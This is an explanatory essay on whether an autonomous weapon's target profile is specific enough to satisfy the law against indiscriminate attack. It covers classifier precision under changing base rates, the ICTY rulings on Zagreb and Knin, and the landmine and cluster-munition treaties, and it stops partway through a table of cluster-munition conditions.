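# Judging whether an AI system's target specification is specific enough to be lawful

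## The rule against indiscriminate attack and how a classifier is scored

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and customary rules that limits how states and armed groups may fight. Its central rule on targeting, the principle of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, meaning those that are not, or cannot be, aimed at a lawful target.

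An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A decision-support system only proposes or ranks targets, and people decide whether to use force. Both need a description of their targets in terms that a sensor can measure, such as a shape, a heat pattern, a radar signal or the behaviour of a telephone. Specialists call this description a target profile.

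The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets international humanitarian law. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The user chooses a target profile, an area and a period of time. Whether that amounts to aiming at something "specific" depends on how well the profile picks out lawful targets in that area and period. Lawyers and statisticians use some of the same words to describe this problem, but with different meanings.

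### What the treaty forbids

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(4) defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack. Subparagraph (a) covers attacks "which are not directed at a specific military objective", as when a gun crew shells a town in the rough direction of the enemy. Subparagraph (b) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic that "cannot be directed" at such an objective, however careful the crew. Subparagraph (c) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A closing clause requires that an attack of any of these kinds be, as a consequence, of a nature to "strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction".

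The usual example under (c) is a biological weapon. An attacker can aim one accurately at a barracks, but the infection then spreads beyond anyone's control. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, an entry in its database of customary law, concedes that the reasoning behind (c) "begs the question as to what those limitations are". A target profile matters mainly for (a) and (b), because it determines what the weapon attacks and has less to do with what happens after the weapon arrives.

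Customary law binds states that never ratified the Protocol. Henckaerts, in *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (2005), lists four relevant rules, all of which apply in both international and non-international conflicts. Rule 11 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Rule 12 repeats the definition in Article 51(4). Rule 13 prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate objectives in a town as a single one. Rule 71 prohibits weapons "which are by nature indiscriminate".

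There is good evidence that the definition is customary law. The diplomatic conference adopted the provision by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it because the paragraph's "very complexity" would, it argued, hamper defence against an invader, but it entered no reservation to the article when it later ratified. The ICRC found no official practice to the contrary, and the supporting practice it cites includes that of states outside the Protocol, such as India and the United States.

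Article 52(2) sets two tests for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel qualifies by its use for as long as troops sleep in it and destroying it would bring the attacker a definite advantage. Separate rules cover people. An attacker may target combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, but may not target anyone who is surrendering or left defenceless by wounds. Under Article 57, anyone planning or deciding on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that its target is lawful.

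The Protocol does not define "specific". *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found no definition in the standard commentaries either. Lawyers have traditionally read "a specific military objective" as "one person or object" that the attacker has identified as a lawful target, which also confirms that the phrase includes people. In November 2022 the institute asked 27 legal experts what "specific" means. They agreed that a specific objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", but disagreed about whether a whole class, such as tanks, could qualify.

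### Judging a weapon and judging an attack

Article 51(4) regulates attacks, and only subparagraphs (b) and (c) concern the character of the weapon. Rule 71 makes that character a separate test, which a state can apply before anyone fires the weapon. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal or expected use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on the circumstances of that attack, so a lawful weapon can be used in an unlawful attack.

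Taken literally, the word "cannot" sets a low bar for the weapon, since almost anything can hit a lone tank in an empty desert. Bruun and colleagues report that some lawyers accept this result and argue that the lawfulness of almost every weapon, even a nuclear one, depends mainly on how people use it. On the ICRC's stricter reading, an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances", so success in a desert trial would not be enough for a weapon that an army buys for use in towns. The ICRC's version is more useful because the buyer must say what normal use is, although the buyer can still define it narrowly.

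The experts in Stockholm could condemn one design in the abstract, a weapon that "targets everything that moves". Beyond that they disagreed. A handful held that a weapon that keeps learning after release is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can assess in advance how it will behave. The ICRC takes a similar view of weapons whose functioning can change during an attack. A few others replied that learning might make a weapon more reliable, if the capability is tested and reviewed first. Several said that the rule on attacks matters much more than the rule on weapons.

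There is also a dispute over how the rule on attacks treats error. Suppose a commander activates a weapon against a certain type of troop carrier in an area where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The ICRC considers that an indiscriminate attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, considers a nearly identical case, in which an anti-tank weapon is used in an area with civilian construction vehicles that match its target profile. The article accepts that such a use may be unlawful but argues that it need not be, because the enemy armour may be critical, the attacker may have no more discriminate weapon available, and the danger to civilians may be proportionate to the military advantage.

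The disagreement is over how to classify a bulldozer that the weapon has mistaken for a tank. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* in effect treats it as incidental damage, which the law weighs against military gain under the rule of proportionality. That is awkward, because incidental damage normally means harm that accompanies a strike on a military objective, and here the weapon selected the bulldozer itself. The ICRC's reading has a different weakness. Every sensor makes errors, so if it is enough to reasonably expect that even one civilian or civilian object will trigger the weapon, nearly every use of an autonomous weapon near civilians is already unlawful. The ICRC would welcome much of that result, since it recommends a treaty that confines these weapons to places without civilians, but a recommendation for new law is weak evidence of what existing law contains.

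Lawyers differ on when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins and on whether several strikes make one attack or many. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement as an attack that starts at activation, the last moment at which a person can make the legal assessment. On that view, the commander must make the assessment in advance for every strike that might follow, across the whole area and the whole active period. A soldier with a rifle judges whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target, but the commander must judge all the vehicles that may pass, most of which nobody has seen yet, so the judgment is partly statistical.

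### From a target profile to recall and precision

A landmine has about the simplest target profile there is. In the 2019 paper *Target Profiles*, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that works on the control of weapons, writes that an anti-personnel mine may fire when more than 10 kg presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when more than 150 kg does. The anti-vehicle mine is intended for vehicles, but anything heavy enough matches its profile. Moyes distinguishes the things the designer intends to hit from the things that match the profile, and attributes the problem to the difference between them. A very narrow profile will miss intended targets whose sensor data do not fit closely enough, while a crude one will include other things and may require tighter control over where and when the weapon is used.

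The gap exists because a profile relies on proxy features, which are measurable features that stand in for legal status. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on engine heat when its commander intends to attack armoured vehicles. Heat stands in for "armoured vehicle", and "armoured vehicle" stands in for "military objective". The first proxy fails for a bus, which also has a hot engine, and the second fails for a tank displayed outside a museum, which contributes nothing to military action.

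In statistical terms, a profile is a binary classifier, which sorts everything it examines into "target" and "not target". Most modern classifiers give each object a score that rises with its resemblance to the target class, and flag the object when the score passes a threshold. In the mine, the score is a weight and the threshold is set by the stiffness of a spring. The system can flag a target, miss a target, flag a non-target, or correctly leave a non-target alone.

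Recall, r, is the share of all true targets that the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of all non-targets that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a designer who raises it to reduce false alarms should expect to miss more targets. The law treats the two errors differently, because missing a tank loses the attacker an opportunity, while flagging a bus may get its passengers killed.

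Precision is the share of the objects a system flags that actually belong to the target class. It therefore gives the chance that an object the weapon has selected is one it should have selected. Weapons engineers use the same word for how close a munition lands to its aim point. In their sense, a bomb that lands within a metre of its aim point is precise even if it was aimed at the wrong building. The ICRC distinguishes a system's reliability in selecting a target from its accuracy in striking the target it has selected.

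"Specific" also has a statistical meaning. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives the synonyms common in medicine: recall is "sensitivity", precision is "positive predictive value", and "specificity" is the share of non-targets that a test correctly does not flag, or 1 − f. A contractor could truthfully advertise a targeting system with 99% specificity. That figure would not establish whether the system aims at a specific military objective, and most of its flags could still be wrong, as the arithmetic below shows.

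All these figures depend on labels. To measure recall, a tester has to know which objects were targets, and on a test range the natural label is a type, such as tank, truck or radar. A perfect score against such labels shows that the system recognises tanks perfectly, but not whether each tank was a military objective at the time.

### What the base rate does to precision

Let b be the base rate, the share of true targets among everything that the system examines. Out of N objects, b·N are targets, and the system flags r·b·N of them. The other (1−b)·N are not targets, and the system flags f·(1−b)·N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

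precision = b·r / (b·r + (1−b)·f)

This is Bayes' theorem, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) concludes from it that precision depends on the base rate, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. Suppose a system examines 100,000 objects with recall r = 0.9 and false-positive rate f = 0.01, which seem very good.

| Targets among the objects | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
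|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

The system is the same in every row, but the share of its flags that are right falls from about 99% when half of the objects are targets to about 8% when one in 1,000 is a target.

Perfect recall would raise precision in the sparse case only from 8% to 9%. A large improvement would take a far lower false-positive rate, and getting back to 99% would take an f of about nine in a million. A stricter threshold would help somewhat. If it cut recall to 0.6 and f to 0.0005, precision at one in 1,000 would rise to about 55%, but the system would miss 40% of the targets and nearly half of its flags would still be wrong.

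Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, uses the ratio of positive to negative cases instead of the base rate, and writes that its effect on the curves "seems not to be well known". Using this ratio makes the rule easy to remember. The ratio of correct to false flags equals the ratio of targets to non-targets multiplied by r/f. In the example r/f is 90, so a ratio of one target to 999 other objects becomes 90 to 999, or roughly one correct flag to eleven false ones.

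The ratio r/f also gives the treaty's phrase "without distinction" a literal meaning. A weapon that flags everything has r = f = 1, so its precision equals the base rate, as it would if the weapon picked objects at random. The system in the table is ninety times as likely to flag a given target as a given non-target, so it distinguishes rather well, but eleven of its twelve flags are still wrong where targets are rare.

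Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that a system sorts correctly, does not reveal this problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can reach 99% accuracy while detecting none of the rare cases, just by never flagging anything. It also notes that false alarms overload the people who must follow them up, who may then begin to ignore true ones. This is the main worry with a decision-support system. Analysts review its proposals before a strike and can in principle reject the eleven bad ones in every twelve, if they have the time and some independent information, whereas an autonomous weapon acts on all twelve.

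Precision is also a limited measure of danger. Between the top row of the table and the row for one in 1,000, precision falls from 99% to 8%, but the number of false flags only doubles, from 500 to 999. The danger of mistaken strikes depends on f and on how many non-targets there are. High precision can make a poor profile look good. With r = 0.9 and a high f of 0.1, a system still reaches 99.9% precision where 99 objects in 100 are targets. The effect of having few non-targets in the area largely explains the practice the ICRC describes, in which armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, or put up barriers to keep them out.

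The false-positive rate f does not depend on the base rate as long as the mix of non-targets stays the same, but a different mix can change it. Suppose a tank-hunting system wrongly flags 1% of cars and vans but 40% of bulldozers. If one non-target in 20 is a bulldozer and the rest are cars and vans, f rises from 1% to nearly 3%, and precision at a base rate of one in 100 drops from 48% to 24%. A commander can therefore learn little about how the system will perform on a building site from a false-positive rate measured without bulldozers.

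### When the conditions of use differ from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. If x is what the sensor records and y is what the object really is, their joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)·P(x) = P(x|y)·P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

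In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between appearance and class, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when contrast and brightness are different. The model's recall and false-positive rate may be much worse at night than in the test report, and nobody can know how much worse without testing it at night.

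In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the mix of targets and non-targets, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a weapon passes its trials on a range where half of the vehicles are tanks, then patrols a road where one in 1,000 is. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as in the trials, but precision falls from 99% to 8%, as in the table. This is the only shift whose effect a commander can work out beforehand, given a decent estimate of the traffic. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that common monitoring tools that track error rates can raise an alarm when only the mix has changed and nothing is wrong with the classifier.

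In concept shift, or concept drift, the same appearance comes to mean something else, so P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, a hotel becomes a military objective by use when troops move in, and a civilian object again when they leave a week later, but a camera that sees only the façade records the same building throughout. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a classifier estimates. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the sensor data never showed whether troops were inside, so someone has to learn from another source that they have left.

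Real deployments mix all of these shifts. An army that takes a tank profile from the desert to a city encounters different backgrounds, a much smaller share of tanks among the vehicles, and bulldozers, all at once. Even in theory, the boundary between covariate and label shift is "subtle" (*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, 2025). In the field it may be impossible to draw, because telling the shifts apart requires knowing what the objects really were. Investigators may establish that for some of the objects a weapon struck, but they will seldom do so for those it passed over.

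Article 51(4) requires a "specific" objective but does not settle what must be specific. It might be the target profile, in which case a lawyer would ask how narrowly the features pick out a lawful kind of target. It might be the weapon, in which case the evidence is its recall and false-positive rate under normal conditions of use. Or it might be the weapon in a particular place during particular hours, in which case the base rate of targets and the presence of civilian objects it could mistake for them, such as bulldozers, matter as much as the weapon's design. The same system can pass on one reading and fail on another, so a court, treaty conference or air-defence crew judging it must choose a reading, even if they do so without realising it.

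## Weapons judged by where they land: Zagreb and Knin, 1995

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague, tried men accused of ordering two bombardments in Croatia in 1995. The weapons were unguided and people chose the targets, so applying the rule on indiscriminate attack meant deciding how many metres from a military objective a rocket or shell can land before a court concludes that nobody aimed it at that objective.

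### The Orkan rockets at Zagreb

On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army attacked Western Slavonia, then held by the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a self-declared Serb state inside Croatia. The Krajina's president, Milan Martić, responded by ordering rocket fire on Zagreb, the Croatian capital. The rockets hit a tram and a school in the city centre on 2 May, and the national theatre and a children's hospital on 3 May. The attacks injured 214 people and killed seven, including a bomb-disposal officer who was trying to defuse a bomblet outside the hospital.

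The ICTY trial judgment in *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007) describes the M-87 Orkan as an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 km, used militarily mainly against soldiers and armoured vehicles. The version fired at Zagreb opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and releases 288 bomblets, each containing 420 pellets, or about 121,000 pellets per rocket. Each pellet is lethal within ten metres, and the bomblets from one rocket cover about two hectares.

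The location of those two hectares is uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with the firing range. The crews fired from 47 to 51 km away. An expert witness calculated from the firing tables that, at 49 km, the rocket's dispersion forms an ellipse extending 972 metres from its centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other. The ellipse covers about 3.2 square kilometres, nearly 160 times the area that one rocket's bomblets cover.

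The Krajina army reported that on 2 May it had fired at the Ministry of Defence, the presidential palace and Zagreb's airport. The only one of these it hit was the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. Martić's lawyers argued that the city contained military targets. The judges considered this irrelevant, because the Orkan, "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", could not hit a specific target. A simple calculation supports their finding. A witness said the ministry complex measured 300 by 400 metres. If rockets aimed at it had spread evenly over the ellipse, about one in 26 would have opened above it. Real rockets cluster somewhat towards the middle, but most would still have missed.

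It is less clear whether the judges condemned the weapon or the way the Krajina army used it, but the better reading is that the Orkan could not be directed at a specific objective in a city from the range at which it was fired. The judges' reasoning depends on that range, although they call the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" without qualification, which sounds like a finding about its nature. Dispersion shrinks as the launcher moves closer, and a two-hectare spread is useful against an armoured column in open country. When the appeals judges upheld the finding in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), they added the words "in the circumstances of the case". On this reading, "cannot" in Article 51(4)(b) refers to the conditions of one attack, so a weapon's success in an empty desert would be no defence for using it in a city.

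The defence relied on a United Nations memorandum that gave a typical dispersion ellipse of only 180 by 165 metres. The appeals judges objected that nobody had explained the calculation or stated the range. They also said that even this figure would hardly make the trial finding unreasonable. That remark is harder to defend, because even if both distances run from the centre of the ellipse, as the expert's did, the ellipse would be about the size of the ministry complex. A rocket aimed at the middle of the complex would nearly always have opened above it or close to its edge, although some bomblets would have fallen in the surrounding streets. As a rule of law, the remark would prohibit most cluster warheads in cities. It probably reflects the deference that appeals judges owe to findings of fact, since they asked only whether a reasonable court could have made the trial finding.

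Martić's lawyers pointed out that the only other rocket system available was the more powerful Luna. The appeals judges held that this had no bearing on whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. Their ruling poses a problem for the argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the lack of a more discriminate weapon can count in an attacker's favour. That lack may matter when a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it does not affect whether a rocket can be aimed.

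The trial judges convicted Martić of attacks on civilians, a crime that requires intent. They inferred the intent partly from the weapon, reasoning that someone who fires a rocket into a crowded city, knowing it cannot hit a specific target, is targeting the city's people. They also noted that news coverage had made the effects of the first attack plain by the second day.

### A weapon "incapable of distinguishing"

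The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states and advises United Nations bodies, had connected the same two ideas a decade earlier. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court said that states must never make civilians the object of attack and "consequently" must never use weapons that are "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets".

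The formula contains no distance or error rate. Even with it, the judges could not conclude with certainty that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, though they found such use "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven on the main answer, and the court held by its president's casting vote that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. It left open an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

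Read literally, the formula fits an autonomous weapon better than a nuclear one, because a weapon with a target profile sorts objects, while a bomb relies on the people who aim it to distinguish between targets. But a weapon would fail a literal test of "incapable" only if its profile flagged civilian objects as readily as military ones. The system in the earlier table would pass even where most of its flags are wrong.

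### Where the 200 metres came from

On 4 August 1995 the Croatian army launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina. General Ante Gotovina, who commanded the southern part of the operation, had ordered his forces to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". At least 900 projectiles fell on Knin, the Krajina's capital, in a day and a half. The towns contained military objectives, and Gotovina's chief of artillery testified that the order meant shelling targets selected in advance.

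To test that explanation, the trial judges measured how far each known impact lay from the nearest target they considered legitimate. They took a shell that landed within 200 metres of such a target as aimed at it, and counted one that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals judges reviewed the testimony behind this figure in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Mladen Markač* (2012). Three witnesses had discussed accuracy:

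| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error described |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 15 m along the axis and 70 to 75 m in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, UN chief of staff in Knin | 130 mm guns and BM-21 rocket launchers | Within 400 m acceptable for a first shot |

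None of them proposed 200 metres, and the trial judges did not explain how they arrived at it. Konings's figures can give a result above or below 200 metres, depending on how the errors are combined. He named four external factors: muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density. Adding 60 metres for each to the 55 metres of internal error gives 295 metres. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 132 metres. Both results apply to a different gun firing from little more than half the distance.

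In 2011 the trial judges sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18. A group of military-law experts then criticized the judgment in a report, saying it rested entirely on a finding that Gotovina had ordered a direct attack on civilians in Knin. *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report* (2012), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that this fundamentally misstated the holding. Besides impact distances, the trial judges had considered the wording of the order, artillery reports and eyewitness accounts. The main issue on appeal became how much of the case could be upheld without the 200-metre standard.

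### The appeal and the dissents

All five appeals judges agreed that the 200-metre standard was an error, because it was "not linked to any evidence". Konings had testified that shelling becomes less accurate with distance, yet the trial judges applied one figure to towns shelled from distances that differed by up to 8 km. For Obrovac, the trial judges had not established what guns the army used or where they were. They had also rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had allowed for factors such as wind, and then adopted a figure that did not allow for them either.

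The judges split three to two over the consequences. The majority held that, without an established margin of error, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. Some of those fired at Knin might have been aimed at passing military vehicles. The majority considered the remaining evidence too ambiguous to support the finding of unlawful attacks and acquitted both men.

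Judge Carmel Agius called this reasoning "unacceptably speculative". He thought the testimony on accuracy was still useful after the majority rejected the 200-metre standard, because it showed that the farther a shell landed from a legitimate target, the less likely it was that anyone had aimed it there. At least 50 shells had landed 300 to 700 metres from any identified target in Knin. He argued that disregarding them raised the margin of error "ad infinitum", so that no pattern of impacts could ever prove an indiscriminate attack. He also cited evidence that the army's coordinates let it plot a target to within a metre, but this is a weak point, because a gun crew can know a target's exact position and still miss it. Judge Fausto Pocar complained that the majority had overturned a standard without replacing it. He asked whether the correct figure was 400 metres, 100 or zero, and whether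 a court should use such a presumption at all.

A simple model shows how much depended on the guns' accuracy, which nobody had established. Suppose crews aimed all 900 shells at legitimate targets in Knin, and their misses followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, s, along and across the line of fire. The share landing more than a distance d from the aim point is then exp(−d²/2s²). If s is 75 metres, fewer than one of the 900 shells should miss by more than 300 metres, so 50 such impacts would be strong evidence that the crews had aimed at something else. If s is 125 metres, lawful fire alone would produce about 50. The majority was therefore right that these impacts prove little without a figure for accuracy.

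Even with s at 125 metres, the chance that a given shell would miss by 700 metres is about one in six million. Crew mistakes and faulty ammunition make wild shots more common than a bell curve predicts, but impacts that far from a target still need an explanation. In Knin, the majority could point to moving vehicles as possible targets. In Benkovac and Gračac, it accepted the trial judges' finding that there was no sign of such targets. Yet shells hit factories about 700 metres from the nearest target in Benkovac and landed near a house about 800 metres away from one in Gračac. Agius has the better argument on those impacts, although a few stray shells would not by themselves prove the whole bombardment unlawful.

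### What a fixed distance can do

The 200-metre standard was itself a binary classifier that used distance as a proxy for the crew's aim. In the model, with s at 125 metres, about 250 of the 900 lawfully aimed shells would land beyond the line and be wrongly classed as unlawful; with s at 75 metres, about 26 would. A shell that hit a house 150 metres from a barracks would be classed as lawful even if the crew had deliberately aimed at the house. Any fixed cut-off produces both kinds of error, and nobody can estimate how many without knowing the weapon, the range and the conditions.

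The appeals judgment does not rule out numerical thresholds. In a footnote, the judges said that they took no position on whether using weapons with particular margins of error would be lawful in particular contexts. They required evidence for the number in a criminal trial, where the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A commander, by contrast, must take precautions before an attack under Article 57, and at that stage doubt is a reason to hold fire. Some armed forces use fixed distances as a precaution of this kind. In the ICTY trial transcript, an artillery witness says that forces in Afghanistan applied a 500-metre limit to unguided artillery and could not fire if civilians were within it. Such a limit can be useful even if it is crude, because setting it too wide leads to a missed opportunity to attack rather than a wrongful conviction.

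Counting the share of shells that land close enough also can't show whether the misses were deliberate. *Gotovina defence*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, quotes the defence as saying that only 13 of at least 1,205 projectiles fell outside a 400-metre margin, "a 99% rate of accuracy". Those 13 could have been random misses or a few rounds deliberately fired at a hospital.

### Missing a target and choosing the wrong one

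Both cases concerned dispersion, the error around a point that a person has chosen. An army can measure it on an empty range, record it in firing tables and correct for wind and temperature when firing. Having more civilians near the target increases casualties but does not affect the weapon's accuracy.

A classifier errs by choosing the wrong point to aim at, and its errors depend on what else is in the area. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the measure used for Knin, distance from the nearest lawful target, is little help in detecting the error, because the bus may be 10 km from any troop carrier or parked beside one. Shells fired at the same point scatter around it, but a system that mistakes one model of bulldozer for a tank is likely to repeat the mistake whenever that model appears in similar conditions.

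## Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions: treaties that limit what may trigger a weapon

A landmine explodes when something presses on it, pulls a wire or comes close enough, and nobody decides at that moment whether the victim is a lawful target. The ICRC therefore describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States have regulated such triggers since at least 1907, when they agreed rules on automatic contact mines at sea. Some of those rules required a mine to become harmless once its user lost control of it. The later treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are more detailed and come closer to a written standard for a target profile than the general rules do.

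### Aiming a mine at a place

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, prohibits the indiscriminate use of mines. Article 3(8) defines this as any "placement" that is not on, or directed against, a military objective, that uses a delivery method which "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", or that is expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. The original 1980 Protocol already applied the same words to placement.

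The phrase "specific military objective" therefore applies to the mine's delivery, not its trigger. Scattering mines across a whole district from an aircraft may fail the test, but burying them by hand rarely will. The objective can be a piece of ground, such as a mountain pass that an enemy column needs, because an object can qualify by its location. Engineers who mine that pass are targeting a specific objective, even though the mines will explode under anyone who walks there.

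Under the Protocol, the death of a shepherd who steps on a mine is incidental loss, to be weighed against military advantage. For mines, at least, this supports the view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a bulldozer mistaken for a tank is incidental damage. The analogy is imperfect because soldiers who lay mines target an area of ground, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the bulldozer and attacks it.

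### Controlling who can reach the trigger

Article 5 covers anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand or from close by. An army may use long-lived ones only inside a marked perimeter that military personnel monitor, with fencing or other means "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". It must clear them before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. If the mines throw their fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees, the unit that placed them may omit the marked and fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours, provided it stays close by and keeps civilians out.

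A mine fires under almost anyone, so its precision is roughly the share of enemy soldiers among the people who reach it. A fence can raise this base rate by keeping civilians out. Suppose one soldier and 99 civilians would cross the ground without a fence, so precision is 1%. If a fence turns back 90% of the civilians but not the soldier, precision rises to 9%. If it turns back 99.9% of them, precision rises to 91%, and the expected number of civilian victims falls from 99 to about 0.1. The mine is the same in all three cases, so its lawfulness depends on the fence and the people who guard it.

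Anti-personnel mines outside such areas, and all those delivered by aircraft or artillery, must self-destruct and have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, to disable any that fail to do so. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These limits shorten the time a mine is dangerous but don't make its trigger more selective, so on its first day it is as dangerous to a child as a mine without a timer. The Protocol sets no comparable limit on how often a mine may kill the wrong person.

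### Why fences were not enough

The ICRC had already supported a total ban since 1994 when it commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer, to study how armies had actually used these mines. The resulting study, *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe* (1996), examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found few instances of use consistent with the law or with military doctrine, even by professional armies. It also judged that self-destructing mines were unlikely to reduce civilian casualties significantly. The ICRC was not neutral on the question, and the study used only open sources, but serving and retired officers from several countries unanimously endorsed its conclusions. The evidence is relevant because a rule that relies on fences works only to the extent that armies maintain them in war.

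Article 5 leaves a gap when an army loses control of a minefield. If enemy action forces the army out of the area and makes compliance unfeasible, it no longer has to mark, guard or clear the minefield. The side that captures the area takes over these duties, but only "to the maximum extent feasible", and it may not know where the mines are.

In 1997 a group of states led by Canada negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, the Ottawa treaty, outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe the negotiations, which they attended for the ICRC. The Convention's Protocol on mines covers those "primarily designed" to explode because of a person. The Ottawa negotiators deleted "primarily" so that nobody could exempt a mine that responds to both people and vehicles. Several states also held that an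 anti-vehicle mine counts as anti-personnel if its anti-tampering device is so sensitive that an innocent touch sets it off. Both decisions classify a mine by what can trigger it, regardless of the army's intended target.

Australia proposed an exemption for mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. This was the closest the negotiators came to allowing a sufficiently specific profile for people. The conference did not accept the proposal, partly because delegates believed that no such mine existed or was under development. The ban does not show that anti-personnel mines were already indiscriminate by nature. An early draft prohibited them because of their "indiscriminate effects", but the drafters removed those words after some delegations objected that the phrase implied past users had broken the law.

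The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines. They take more weight to trigger, which protects people on foot but not a family in a car. According to the ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), anti-vehicle mines on civilian roads remain a serious threat in many areas.

The United States, Russia and China stayed outside the ban. A U.S. Congress report on the Protocol says the American military wanted to keep self-deactivating mines, which stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank minefields on foot. The military argument for mines has since gained support in Europe. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice of withdrawal from the ban, and Ukraine moved to suspend it. Tollefsen and Evans, who head ICRC units, report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that the five withdrawing states cited national security and military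 necessity. The paper counters that technology has greatly reduced the value of these mines.

The ICRC's *Landmines and explosive remnants* adds that coalition forces breached the minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003. That example proves little about a border in eastern Europe, because the coalition controlled the air and had far better equipment than the defenders. The difficulty of controlling a minefield is a stronger objection. The ICRC's *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025) notes that safe laying takes specialists, accurate maps, and reliable marking and fencing. It cites the deaths of 55 Australian soldiers between 1967 and 1971 as an example of the danger to an army's own side. A government that withdraws from the ban but remains bound by the Protocol must again rely on fences and timers, so it needs to show that it can maintain them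 during an invasion, not that mines have become more selective.

### Five conditions for a submunition

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) regulates the weapon itself instead of the ground around it. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions:

| Condition | Danger it mainly addresses |
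|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Explosions spread over a wide area |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Large numbers of small bomblets |
| Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object" | Explosions wherever a bomblet happens to land |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Unexploded remnants |
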